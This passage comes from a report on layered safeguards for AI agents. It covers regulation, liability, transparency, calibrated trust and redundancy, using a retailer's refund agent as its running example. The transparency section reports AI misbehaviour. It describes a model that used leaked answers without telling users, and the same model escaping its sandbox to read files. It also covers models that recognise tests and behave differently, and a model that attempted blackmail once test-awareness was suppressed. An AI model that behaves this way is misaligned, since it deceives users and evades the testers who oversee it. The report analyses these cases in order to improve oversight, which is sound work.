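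Companies that sign this chapter must assess such risks, protect their unreleased models from theft and report serious incidents. The deadline for an initial incident report ranges from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), before releasing a model, these companies must also send a report on its risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body.

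Each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the company must set its criteria in advance and in measurable terms, which prevents it from relaxing them just before a launch. It can still revise them between models, as Anthropic did with its research threshold.

Signing the code is optional, and Meta publicly refused in 2025, but the Act binds companies whether they sign or not. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the Act, but the European Parliament notes that the code offers no such presumption.

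The European Commission can evaluate AI models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It made its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after these powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). However, the unit that evaluates models has a staff of only 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The unit will depend heavily on companies' own reports and on tips. The Commission has also opened a complaint form and a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

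### Liability for what an agent does

Existing law can make a company pay for its AI system's mistakes even where no AI statute applies. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the closest case to the refund agent, the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger they could claim a bereavement discount after the flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. If the refund agent promises a customer $90, the retailer may owe $90 even if its returns policy doesn't allow the refund.

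Suppliers can be liable too. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Mobley v Workday*, in which a US court allowed a claim that a company selling AI screening tools had acted as an employer's agent. It also describes a suit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. No court has yet ruled on that allegation.

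Blycha and colleagues argue that an agent's unpredictability is a weak defence for the company that deployed it, because courts usually ask whether the company could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. So many agents are publicly known to have exceeded their instructions that a deployer ought to expect it. Blycha and colleagues also doubt that courts can trace responsibility quickly enough when agents from several companies interact, and propose a registry that ties every agent to a legally responsible person. Courts have so far handled simple cases such as Air Canada's, where one company ran one chatbot. Responsibility would be harder to trace for a purchase that passes through a shop, an AI provider and a payment service.

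The EU is also extending product liability to software, under national laws due to take effect on 9 December 2026. People will be able to claim for injury, damaged property and lost personal data without proving negligence. The rules will not cover purely financial losses, so if the agent wrongly refused a customer a refund, the customer would still have to rely on contract or consumer law.

### State laws in America

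The best-known American statutes apply to the companies that build the largest models, not to retailers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, puts its main duties on companies that develop such models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, has a similar revenue threshold and requires incident reports within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

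Both laws mainly require governance and disclosure. They let each company choose its own safeguards and then hold it to what it has published. This makes false promises riskier, but it could also encourage vague ones, which are harder to break.

The fines are small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with yearly revenue of $50 billion earns $1 million in about ten and a half minutes. The EU's maximum of 3% would cost it $1.5 billion, or 11 days of revenue. The publicity of a state lawsuit may matter more to such a company than the fine.

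The federal government has tried to stop states from making their own AI rules. A moratorium on state AI laws was proposed in Congress, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it in July 2025. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to override them. The order can't override state laws by itself, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Supporters of a single national standard argue that 50 sets of rules would burden small companies most. Opponents reply that overriding state laws before Congress agrees on a replacement would leave no rules.

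### Voluntary guidance for agents

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026) is the official guidance that best fits the refund agent, though it isn't binding. It covers organisations that deploy agents as well as those that build them. It recommends limiting an agent's tools and access from the start, making named people accountable, adding technical controls, and telling users what the agent can do. It therefore includes all four kinds of measure. The legal part relies on existing law, since organisations remain responsible for what their agents do.

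Britain has a voluntary code on AI security with 13 principles. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, commissioned by the UK government, warns of "excessive agency", where a system can act beyond its intended scope. The guide's measures against misuse include human oversight, access control, rate limits and logging. One example is a small retailer whose chatbot recommends products and tracks orders. The refund agent also sends money, so the retailer deploying it should treat the guide's advice for that chatbot as a minimum.

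| Instrument | Whom it binds | Main kind of measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | All four kinds | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Model providers | Governance, security and disclosure | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Governance and disclosure | In force |
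| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Governance and disclosure | In force from January 2027 |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Nobody | All four kinds | Voluntary |
| UK security code | Nobody | Technical security | Voluntary |

### Utah's acne prescriptions

A regulator can also permit a single deployment and attach conditions to it. A state-approved pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that the system may choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

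The short list is a safety constraint that works even if the system's medical judgement is poor. For example, it excludes oral isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The physician's role restricts the system's autonomy, but this restriction loosens in stages. In the first stage the physician can prevent a bad prescription, but later can only detect it, possibly after the patient has started using the cream.

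Statisticians use the *rule of three* to work out what a clean record proves. If each prescription has the same independent chance p of being wrong, the chance of n correct prescriptions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n

With no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. With none in 500, it could be as high as about 0.6%, and a single error would raise that limit to just under 1%. The first stage is also easy to pass by luck, because a system that makes errors in 1% of cases has a 37% chance of making none in 100 patients.

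These limits assume that the physician notices every error. If the physician notices only half, the limits double to 6% and 1.2%. They also apply to the average across all patients, so the error rate for a particular group could be higher. For example, acne can look different on darker skin. If 50 of the 500 patients have dark skin and the physician finds no errors among them, the error rate for that group could still plausibly be as high as about 6%. A new version of the model would also need a new record.

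The weekly sample has to catch any later decline. Suppose the system writes 200 prescriptions a week, the physician checks 20 of them, and the error rate rises to 2%. The physician would have about a 33% chance of finding an error in any one week, so finding the first would take three weeks on average. By then, about 12 patients would have received a wrong prescription. That may be acceptable for a mild skin cream, but it would not be for a blood thinner.

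If the retailer raises the refund agent's limit in similar stages, it should decide in advance how many errors would stop the agent from moving to the next stage. Otherwise, reaching the 500th claim would show little about whether the agent is ready for a higher limit.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments buy AI systems as well as regulate them, and they can oppose safeguards that a provider wants to keep. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

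The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A military that relies on a model has reason to worry if the supplier can change the model's behaviour during an operation. There is also a democratic argument for the government's side, that elected officials and the law, not a private company, should decide what the armed forces may do. The argument for Anthropic is that a supplier may set conditions on what it sells, and that the government may not punish it for defending those conditions in public.

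Courts have ruled both for and against Anthropic. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, and the majority accepted the government's security argument. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that on 13 October the company requested a rehearing. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), reports that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

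The dispute complicates layered protection because one side sees the provider's control over its model as a safeguard and the other sees it as a hazard. The retailer benefits if its provider can correct a dangerous model or cut off a customer who misuses it. Another customer of the same provider may reasonably fear losing the service at a critical moment. Usage restrictions also protect the public only while the provider can withstand pressure to drop them. A retailer that objects to a restriction can buy elsewhere, but a government can try to penalise the provider for refusing to remove it.

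### Whether compliance becomes a ceiling

Some people worry that companies will do only what the law requires. Compliance takes staff time, and a manager with a limited budget may prefer work that an inspector will check. An official standard can make this worse, because a company that meets it is presumed to have done enough. A company may also assume that someone else is responsible, and can easily mistake its supplier's paperwork for its own safeguards. An adviser writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, repeatedly found that deployers of high-risk systems saw their duties as "the vendor's job" and lacked evidence of how they used and monitored their systems. This is only one person's experience with clients.

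A legal minimum still helps wherever companies would otherwise do less, and a well-written duty can demand more as technology improves. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible through design, so a safeguard that satisfies it in 2028 may be too weak by 2030. Under American negligence law, a company can also be liable despite complying with a safety statute, because compliance usually counts in its favour but does not prove that it was careful enough.

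The reply is convincing for open-ended duties that someone enforces, but less so for duties a company can meet with a document. It is also weak where the law requires almost nothing. A retailer that relied on the AI Act alone for safety would tell customers they were talking to an AI and give its staff some training, but it would set no limit on refunds.

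## Transparency about capabilities and calibrated trust

Transparency about capabilities means giving people the information they need to decide whether to believe an AI system. When the refund agent refuses a claim, the customer needs to know how often it is wrong about similar claims and how to get a person to review the decision. A notice that "you are talking to an AI" does not provide this information. Transparency cannot block a payment, so it reduces harm only if it changes what someone does.

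### Trust, trustworthiness and calibrated trust

*Trust* is a person's willingness to depend on a system, and *trustworthiness* is whether the system does a particular task well enough to deserve that trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. The refund agent may be trustworthy at reading order dates but not at judging photos of broken plates, so a clerk should trust it more on the first task.

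Clerks need to know more than the agent's overall accuracy to calibrate their trust. Suppose the agent is right in 90 of 100 proposals. A clerk who approves all of them makes 90 correct decisions. Another clerk approves 90 at random to match the agent's 90% accuracy. On average, this clerk approves 81 good proposals and rejects one bad one, for a total of 82 correct decisions. Clerks can do better than approving everything only if they know which proposals to doubt.

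People trust AI both too much and too little. *CRiDiT* (2026), a small testbed for hiring, financial and legal decisions, recorded over-trust at 55 of 144 steps, under-trust at 48 and calibrated trust at 41. Non-experts making financial decisions over-trusted the AI at 20 of 27 steps and were never well calibrated. Every session began in under-trust by design, which inflates the under-trust count, and the sample is too small to show how common either error is elsewhere.

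### Who can use which information

| Information | Who can act on it | What they might do |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Deployer | Decide which tasks and tools to give the agent |
| Limits | User, clerk | Check the kinds of case it handles badly |
| Test results | Deployer, regulator | Compare models and set limits |
| Safeguards | Deployer | Add layers where the provider has none |
| Incidents | Regulator, other deployers | Look for the same fault elsewhere |

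The public can use any of these to put pressure on companies, usually through journalists and researchers. People in different roles need different things, so *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) asked participants to imagine particular jobs, such as choosing a model for a chatbot or briefing a government on new rules.

For disclosure to reduce harm, the information must be accurate and reach the person who decides, and that person must understand it and change how much they rely on the system. Suppose a provider finds that its model sometimes reads $8.90 as $89. Disclosing this error prevents mistaken refunds only if the provider reports it correctly, the retailer tells its clerks, and the clerks understand the warning and start checking decimal points. If the provider publishes it only in a long technical appendix, the clerks may never see it.

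### How accurate the published results are

A *system card* is a document in which a developer describes a model's tests, limits and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and includes unflattering results. In one test, Anthropic left the solutions to coding tasks where the model could find them, and 70.1% of the time Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without telling the user. The card also reports that during outside testing the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic rates as a low-severity incident. A deployer could learn from the coding test not to rely on the model's account of how it reached an answer.

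Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, as developers usually do. A system card can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, has a changelog dated two days after its publication. According to the copy in *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the company had changed how one set of safeguards behaved as well as its description of them.

The model that a card describes may not be the one that answers. When Fable 5's safety filters flagged a prompt, Anthropic's own apps sent it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer. Outside testers who connected to the model directly got a refusal instead, so the score depended partly on whether they counted the refusal as a failure or passed the question to the older model.

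Some benchmark results overstate a model's ability because the model has already seen the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reran two models on 89 coding tasks after small changes to the requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the new versions may have been harder, which would explain part of the drop.

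The same study found more direct evidence in ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. After answering one question from a well-known coding test, the model wrote out the next four, with their official solutions and a typing error from the original. Across many such runs, it reproduced 96% of that test. Its average score on 20 tests was 85.2, the highest of four models, but fell to 68.6, the lowest, when the researchers marked every recited question as wrong. The true figure is probably in between, since the model could have solved some of the recited questions anyway.

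The retailer's own tests can leak in the same way. If the provider trains on customers' conversations, the 500 staged frauds may end up in the next model's training data. Staff should therefore rewrite some of them before each test.

Other results underestimate ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites the observation that models which fail a task without tools often succeed with better tools and prompts. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that providers publish their results as lower bounds, together with the test conditions, because an outsider with more computing power or better software may get more out of the same model. Underestimating a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating it, because a deployer who reads "the model cannot do this" may leave out a safeguard. It is more useful for the deployer's planning to report that "the model failed in 50 attempts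 with these tools".

### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently as a result. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three closed-model families the newest model scored highest.

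These scores are probably upper limits, because Li and colleagues asked the question directly. A model may not consider it unprompted, or may not act on its conclusion. Some apparent recognition of tests may also be recognition of a writing style, because which model had written a real conversation explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models, but that the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of reasoning models that found little effect. However, Bharadwaj discusses a study by the research company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute that concluded that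 models which mention being tested appear safer than they are.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the model classifies the test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the open model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it classified them as tests of its ability to follow instructions than when it classified them as tests of its limits. An average over both kinds of test could show almost no effect.

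*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* describes an experiment in which a model had an opportunity to blackmail someone. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to recognising a test, the share of runs in which the model mentioned being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and the share in which it attempted blackmail rose from zero to 7% (13 of 180 runs). If the unaltered model also had 180 runs, a tester would have concluded that its true blackmail rate was probably below 1.7%. However, the suppression may have affected more than test recognition, so the rate in real use is not necessarily 7%.

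Evaluators sometimes withhold results when a model recognises that it is being tested. Willison (2025) cites Anthropic's decision not to report full results from three staged scenarios because Claude Haiku 4.5 had so often recognised them as tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment for the same reason. Withholding a result is better than publishing a misleading one, but it leaves the deployer without a measurement. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its results.

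The retailer can make its tests harder to recognise. Staff could submit staged claims through ordinary customer accounts, at ordinary hours and with the usual spelling mistakes, or replay old claims whose outcomes they know.

### What companies leave out

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two people scored each item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while Midjourney and xAI each scored 14.

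The average was 58 in 2024, but the two years are not directly comparable because only nine indicators stayed the same and many of the others became stricter. Still, there were some real reversals. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

For someone combining safeguards, the individual answers are more useful than the totals.

| Information disclosed | Companies, of 13 |
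|---|---|
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Tests of capabilities | 12 |
| Which risks the company considered | 9 |
| Which safeguards it built into the model | 8 |
| Which safeguard addresses which risk | 5 |
| Tests of risks, done before release and reported at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well the safeguards work | 3 |
| How far the training data overlaps with the tests | 0 |

Only three companies gave deployers any basis for estimating a safeguard's miss rate, and none gave them a way to correct a test score for leaked questions. The index measures disclosure, not safety, so a company that published very poor results could still score well. It also covers models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced.

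Products built on these models are even less well documented. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has 45 entries for each of 30 widely used agents, as of 31 December 2025. The researchers used public sources and invited the companies to correct the entries, but only four sent substantive comments. Eight of the entries for each agent concerned safety, and 135 of these 240 safety entries (56%) were empty. For agents that businesses configure for their own use, the share was 66%. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information on outside testing for 23.

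An empty entry means the researchers found nothing public, so some of these companies may test thoroughly without saying so. But unpublished testing doesn't help a deployer that has to choose a product from public information. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for German public authorities, points out that poor documentation shifts the work of assessing risk from the provider to the institution that adopts the system.

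Staufer and colleagues also found that 21 of the 30 agents had no documented default for telling people they are dealing with an AI. Business platforms generally leave this to the customer. They describe the resulting agent as a joint product of the platform and the business, neither of which can fully see what the other contributed. The retailer should therefore ask for the missing test results before it signs a contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

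### Whether people understand and use what they learn

Automation bias can make accurate information useless, because people accept the machine's answer without consulting that information. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, early evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that dependence on AI tools weakens critical thinking and promotes this bias.

People appear to rely on AI most when they are unsure of themselves. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 trials in which 27 people first gave an answer that differed from the AI's. Those with the lowest confidence in their own answer switched to the AI's in 81.8% of trials, and those with the highest in 35.9%. The analysis was exploratory, and switching is sensible when the AI is right. But the pattern suggests that new clerks at the retailer would be the most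 likely to follow the agent, so they most need an accurate list of its weaknesses.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations raised participants' confidence in an AI's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An agent that writes three fluent paragraphs in support of a $400 refund may therefore be more persuasive than one that writes a single sentence, even when both are wrong.

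Displaying the AI's confidence has had mixed results. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which the display helped people calibrate their trust but did not, by itself, improve the decisions that people and AI made together. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question answering, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people changed their decision, but explanation quality made a substantial difference. The displayed figure may also be wrong, since models are often confident about incorrect answers.

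Telling people that they are dealing with an AI can lower their trust in it without telling them how well it works. In a 2019 field experiment by Luo, Tong and colleagues, more than 6,200 customers of a financial company received sales calls from a person or a chatbot. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as well as skilled staff, but when the same chatbot identified itself at the start, purchases fell by nearly 80%. The experiment predates today's chatbots, and because it measured sales, it does not show whether the customers who hung up made worse decisions. Customers may still be entitled to know what they are talking to, but this kind of disclosure should not count as a safeguard against the AI's mistakes.

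Some designs look more promising. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites studies in which over-reliance fell when people had to engage with an explanation before deciding, and in which explanations helped most when they showed where the AI might fail. Practice is another option. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), 200 people predicted whether an AI's answer was correct from its stated confidence alone. The AI was either well calibrated, overconfident, underconfident or most confident when wrong. The exercise took about nine minutes, so the retailer could give clerks a similar one using old claims and compare their judgement before and after.

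### Objections to disclosure

Published details can help attackers. If the retailer announces that no clerk reviews claims under $100, fraudsters will submit claims for $95. The same objection applies to a provider that describes its security measures. Wan and colleagues reply that disclosure can be useful without that much detail. Eight of the 13 companies in their index described how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

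Tiered access is a way to share details that would be dangerous to publish. Anthropic already does this with its model: the public gets Fable 5.1, while vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions in areas such as biology. Information can be tiered too, with rates disclosed to the public and methods to a regulator or auditor. The drawback is that everyone else has to trust the auditor without seeing the evidence, as METR's readers did when Anthropic redacted most of the important evidence. The retailer should not depend on secrecy, because a patient fraudster can find the $100 limit by trial and error.

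Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure about training data, and that disclosing risks could expose a company to more legal claims. IBM disclosed everything the index covers about the data, computing and other resources behind its model, which shows that a company can do so and stay in business. But IBM may have had less to lose than a company competing to build the most capable model. A deployer can avoid most of this conflict. The retailer needs to know how often the model misjudges a claim, not what its training data cost, and an outside auditor could measure that error rate without publishing anything else.

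A harder objection to answer is that nobody reads system cards. Even a writer who reviews every major release used the heading "Another Week Another Giant System Card" in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*. A clerk with 40 claims to judge will not open one. Providing short statements about a single task is better than shortening system cards, because specialists still need the detail. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a "model facts" label for hospital staff, based on food and medicine labels, that presented calibration information and improved how well trust matched performance.

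Reviewers can catch many more errors if they know where the agent tends to make them. Suppose the agent proposes 300 refunds above $100 and 12 are wrong. Nine of these are among the 60 claims for missing parcels, and three are among the other 240. The clerks have time to check 60 claims thoroughly. If they know only that 4% of proposals are wrong, they may choose claims at random and will find two or three errors on average. If they know that 15% of the missing-parcel proposals are wrong, they can check all 60 of those and find nine errors.

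### What to tell the customer, the clerk and the regulator

The customer needs to know what the agent is and what to do if it is wrong:

> This is an AI system. It can make mistakes, especially about missing parcels. If it refuses your claim, you can choose "ask a person" and a clerk will reply by noon tomorrow.

A customer with a valid claim would then appeal instead of giving up. These appeals also help the retailer find wrongful refusals, which its payment limits cannot detect. If the agent wrongly refuses 20 claims a day and one customer in 50 appeals, the retailer hears about one case every two and a half days. If half of them appeal, it hears about ten a day and can look for a pattern. The notice leaves out the $100 limit and the signs of fraud the retailer looks for, because honest customers don't need them.

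The clerk needs a statement about the type of claim on the screen, shown next to the evidence and before the agent's recommendation:

> This case concerns a missing parcel. In last month's audit, 9 of the agent's 60 proposals of this type were wrong. The agent has not seen the courier's scan or the delivery photo, so both need to be checked.

A clerk who reads this would open the courier's record before approving a $400 refund, and could spend less time on claims where the agent is usually right. The figures have to come from an independent audit. The retailer should update the text whenever the results change, because clerks with approval fatigue will stop noticing a warning that is always the same.

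The regulator needs enough detail to check the retailer's claims, whether the law requires a report or the regulator requests one. A useful report would give the model's version, the agent's limits and tools, the miss and false-alarm rates with the test conditions, refusal rates for different groups of customers, and every known leak or large mistaken payment. It should also list what the retailer has not tested. The regulator could then ask for the logs behind an unusual refusal rate, or order the retailer to suspend the agent. It could also compare reports from different retailers. A retailer with two leaked addresses may blame chance, but a regulator that receives similar reports from nine retailers using the same model can ask the provider to look for a common cause.

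## How measures weaken one another and leave gaps

The case for adding a safeguard depends on the existing ones staying as strong as they were, and they may not. Suppose the retailer's clerks catch half of the frauds they review, and the retailer adds a filter that catches 20% of frauds before they reach the clerks. If the clerks relax because of the filter and catch only 30% of the rest, the two layers together miss 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, of frauds, compared with the 50% that the clerks missed alone.

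A new layer therefore helps only if:

p₂ × p₁′ < p₁

Here p₂ is the new layer's miss rate, p₁ is the old layer's miss rate before the change, and p₁′ is the old layer's miss rate afterwards on the cases the new layer lets through. A new layer that has a lower miss rate than the old one had always passes this test. For example, a filter that caught 60% of frauds would reduce losses even if the clerks stopped reading claims. The risk comes from weak new layers that people trust too much.

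### Sagan's argument about nuclear guards

The best-known argument that extra layers can do harm concerns guards at nuclear sites. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts told the US Congress that these sites needed more guards. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons.

One is common-mode error, in which an added component brings down the whole system. As Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, retells Sagan's example, an aircraft with more engines is less likely to lose all of them, but more likely to have one catch fire and destroy the plane. Among guards, the equivalent of the fire is a recruit who works for the terrorists. If each engine stops with probability q and causes a fatal fire with probability c, the chance of losing an aircraft with n engines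 is approximately:

P = qⁿ + n·c

With q at 1% and c at 0.01%, the risk is 1.01% with one engine, 0.03% with two and 0.04% with four. Adding a second engine greatly reduces the risk, but adding a fourth increases it. In the beta-factor model, extra layers eventually stop helping, but here they eventually do harm because each one adds its own chance of disaster. The retailer has a similar problem with leaked addresses, because every extra safeguard that reads customer records needs a credential that someone could steal or misuse.

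Another reason is shirking, where people put less effort into a check when they believe others will do it too. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently had switches installed upside down although more than 100 people had reviewed it. This is a guess about one accident, and the reviewers might have missed the fault for other reasons.

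The third is overcompensation, which means taking more risk in response to a safety measure and so using up the safety it added. If a new filter halves the number of successful frauds and the head of customer service responds by doubling the agent's limit to $200, fraudsters who always claim the maximum will take as much as before.

Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, adds that backups make a system more complex. They increase the number of parts and the ways those parts can interact, and they require a system that detects a failure and switches to the backup. Engineers cannot simply duplicate that switching system, because the duplicates would need a further system to choose between them. Downer also cites Sagan's finding that false signals from safety devices and backups in the American missile-warning system had nearly started nuclear wars.

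### How much the layers weaken one another

Sagan's argument shows that extra guards can backfire, but whether they do depends on how strong these effects are. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, tested this by changing one assumption in Sagan's model of shirking. In that model, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85, or by 0.95, for each guard added. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming guards succeed or fail independently.

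| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 | Each addition multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, adding a third guard does slight harm and adding a sixth makes the whole force useless. Neither of Bunn's assumptions leads to such a collapse. Bunn finds the multiplying version more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't think those forces are useless. He acknowledges that no public data showed which curve was right.

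More people can also make each person more effective. Guards at some American power plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to lose, so reinforcements might persuade them to stay and fight. A larger force also makes it possible to require two people to be present wherever a single traitor could cause a catastrophe. But Bunn adds that hiring in a hurry can mean weaker background checks, shorter training and tired staff, which are dangers Sagan had not mentioned.

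Other replies go further. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argues that Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais (2009), in *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures*, call unqualified criticism of redundancy misguided, because its value depends on how common shared-cause failures are, how many backups already exist, and how much another would cost. They would rather engineers looked for the shared causes. George Apostolakis questioned whether guards count as redundant components, since one guard may be unable to do the job alone.

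Ghaffarzadegan simulated a security force whose managers hire more guards whenever security falls short. Common-mode error made the system backfire. Security rose at first, then fell before it reached the target, and the managers responded by hiring even more guards. Shirking made this worse. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself, but it made the system more vulnerable to one. These results depend heavily on the model's assumption that the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows. A retailer that adds filters without adding anyone to maintain them is in a similar position, although it can increase its capacity by hiring an engineer.

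Neither side measured the effect, so the third premise isn't safe to assume, though it isn't generally false either. Bunn proposed using data from mock attacks designed by teams independent of the guards. The retailer could similarly send staged frauds directly to its clerks before and after the filter goes live. With 100 frauds in each period, it would usually detect a fall in the clerks' catch rate from 50% to 30%, but not from 50% to 45%.

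### Six kinds of gap

Sagan's mechanisms mostly concern layers that do the same job. A deployment combines software, staff, contracts and laws, so its layers can weaken one another in more ways than guards can. Six kinds of gap are worth looking for.

A *shared dependency* is something that several layers need in order to work. In 1996 the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 shut down because a number was too large for it to handle, and its identical backup failed for the same reason. Yellman distinguishes failures with a common external cause from cascading failures, where one part's failure causes the next. Downer gives an example of each. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747, although the crew later restarted them and landed. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three hydraulic systems.

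Layers should be of different kinds if a common external cause, such as a fault in the retailer's shared order database, could make several of them fail. A failure can also cascade from one layer to another, as it could if the filter crashed and sent the clerks hundreds of extra claims, and preventing this requires a barrier between the layers. Staff can look for such links by listing the logins, data, people and anything else each layer needs in the retailer's inventory, then checking for items that appear more than once.

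The inventory should also record when someone last tested each backup, because an idle one can fail without anyone noticing. If a backup has a 1% chance of breaking in any month and staff test it once a year, it will be broken about 6% of the time on average. Monthly tests reduce that to 0.5%.

*Relaxed vigilance* occurs when people check less carefully because another layer exists. It adds to approval fatigue, and it can become part of an organisation's training. Before the 1982 flight, the aviation industry thought the loss of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat the signs as faulty instruments. A retailer with three fraud checks could make the same mistake by telling clerks that a claim that has passed two must be honest. The remedy is to make one named person responsible for each check and to measure how well that check works on its own. Managers should also wait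 for the measured result before using a new safeguard to justify loosening an old limit.

An *unowned duty* is one that each party thinks the other is performing. The retailer may assume that its provider screens customers' messages for prompt injections, while the provider assumes that the retailer does, because only the retailer knows what a normal refund request looks like. Both companies can comply with their contracts and still leave the messages unscreened. A written list that assigns each duty to one party helps, but people can misread it. Asking each other for recent evidence, such as last month's test results, is safer.

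One measure can also *block another or deprive it of what it needs*. If the agent's cap of 50,000 tokens per conversation also covers the fraud filter, the longest and most suspicious conversations will run out of tokens before the filter has checked them. A privacy rule that deletes all chats after 30 days leaves investigators with little to read when a fraud is discovered after 60. A provider's safety filter may block a request from the retailer's own analyst for help studying a set of prompt injections, because the request looks like an attacker's.

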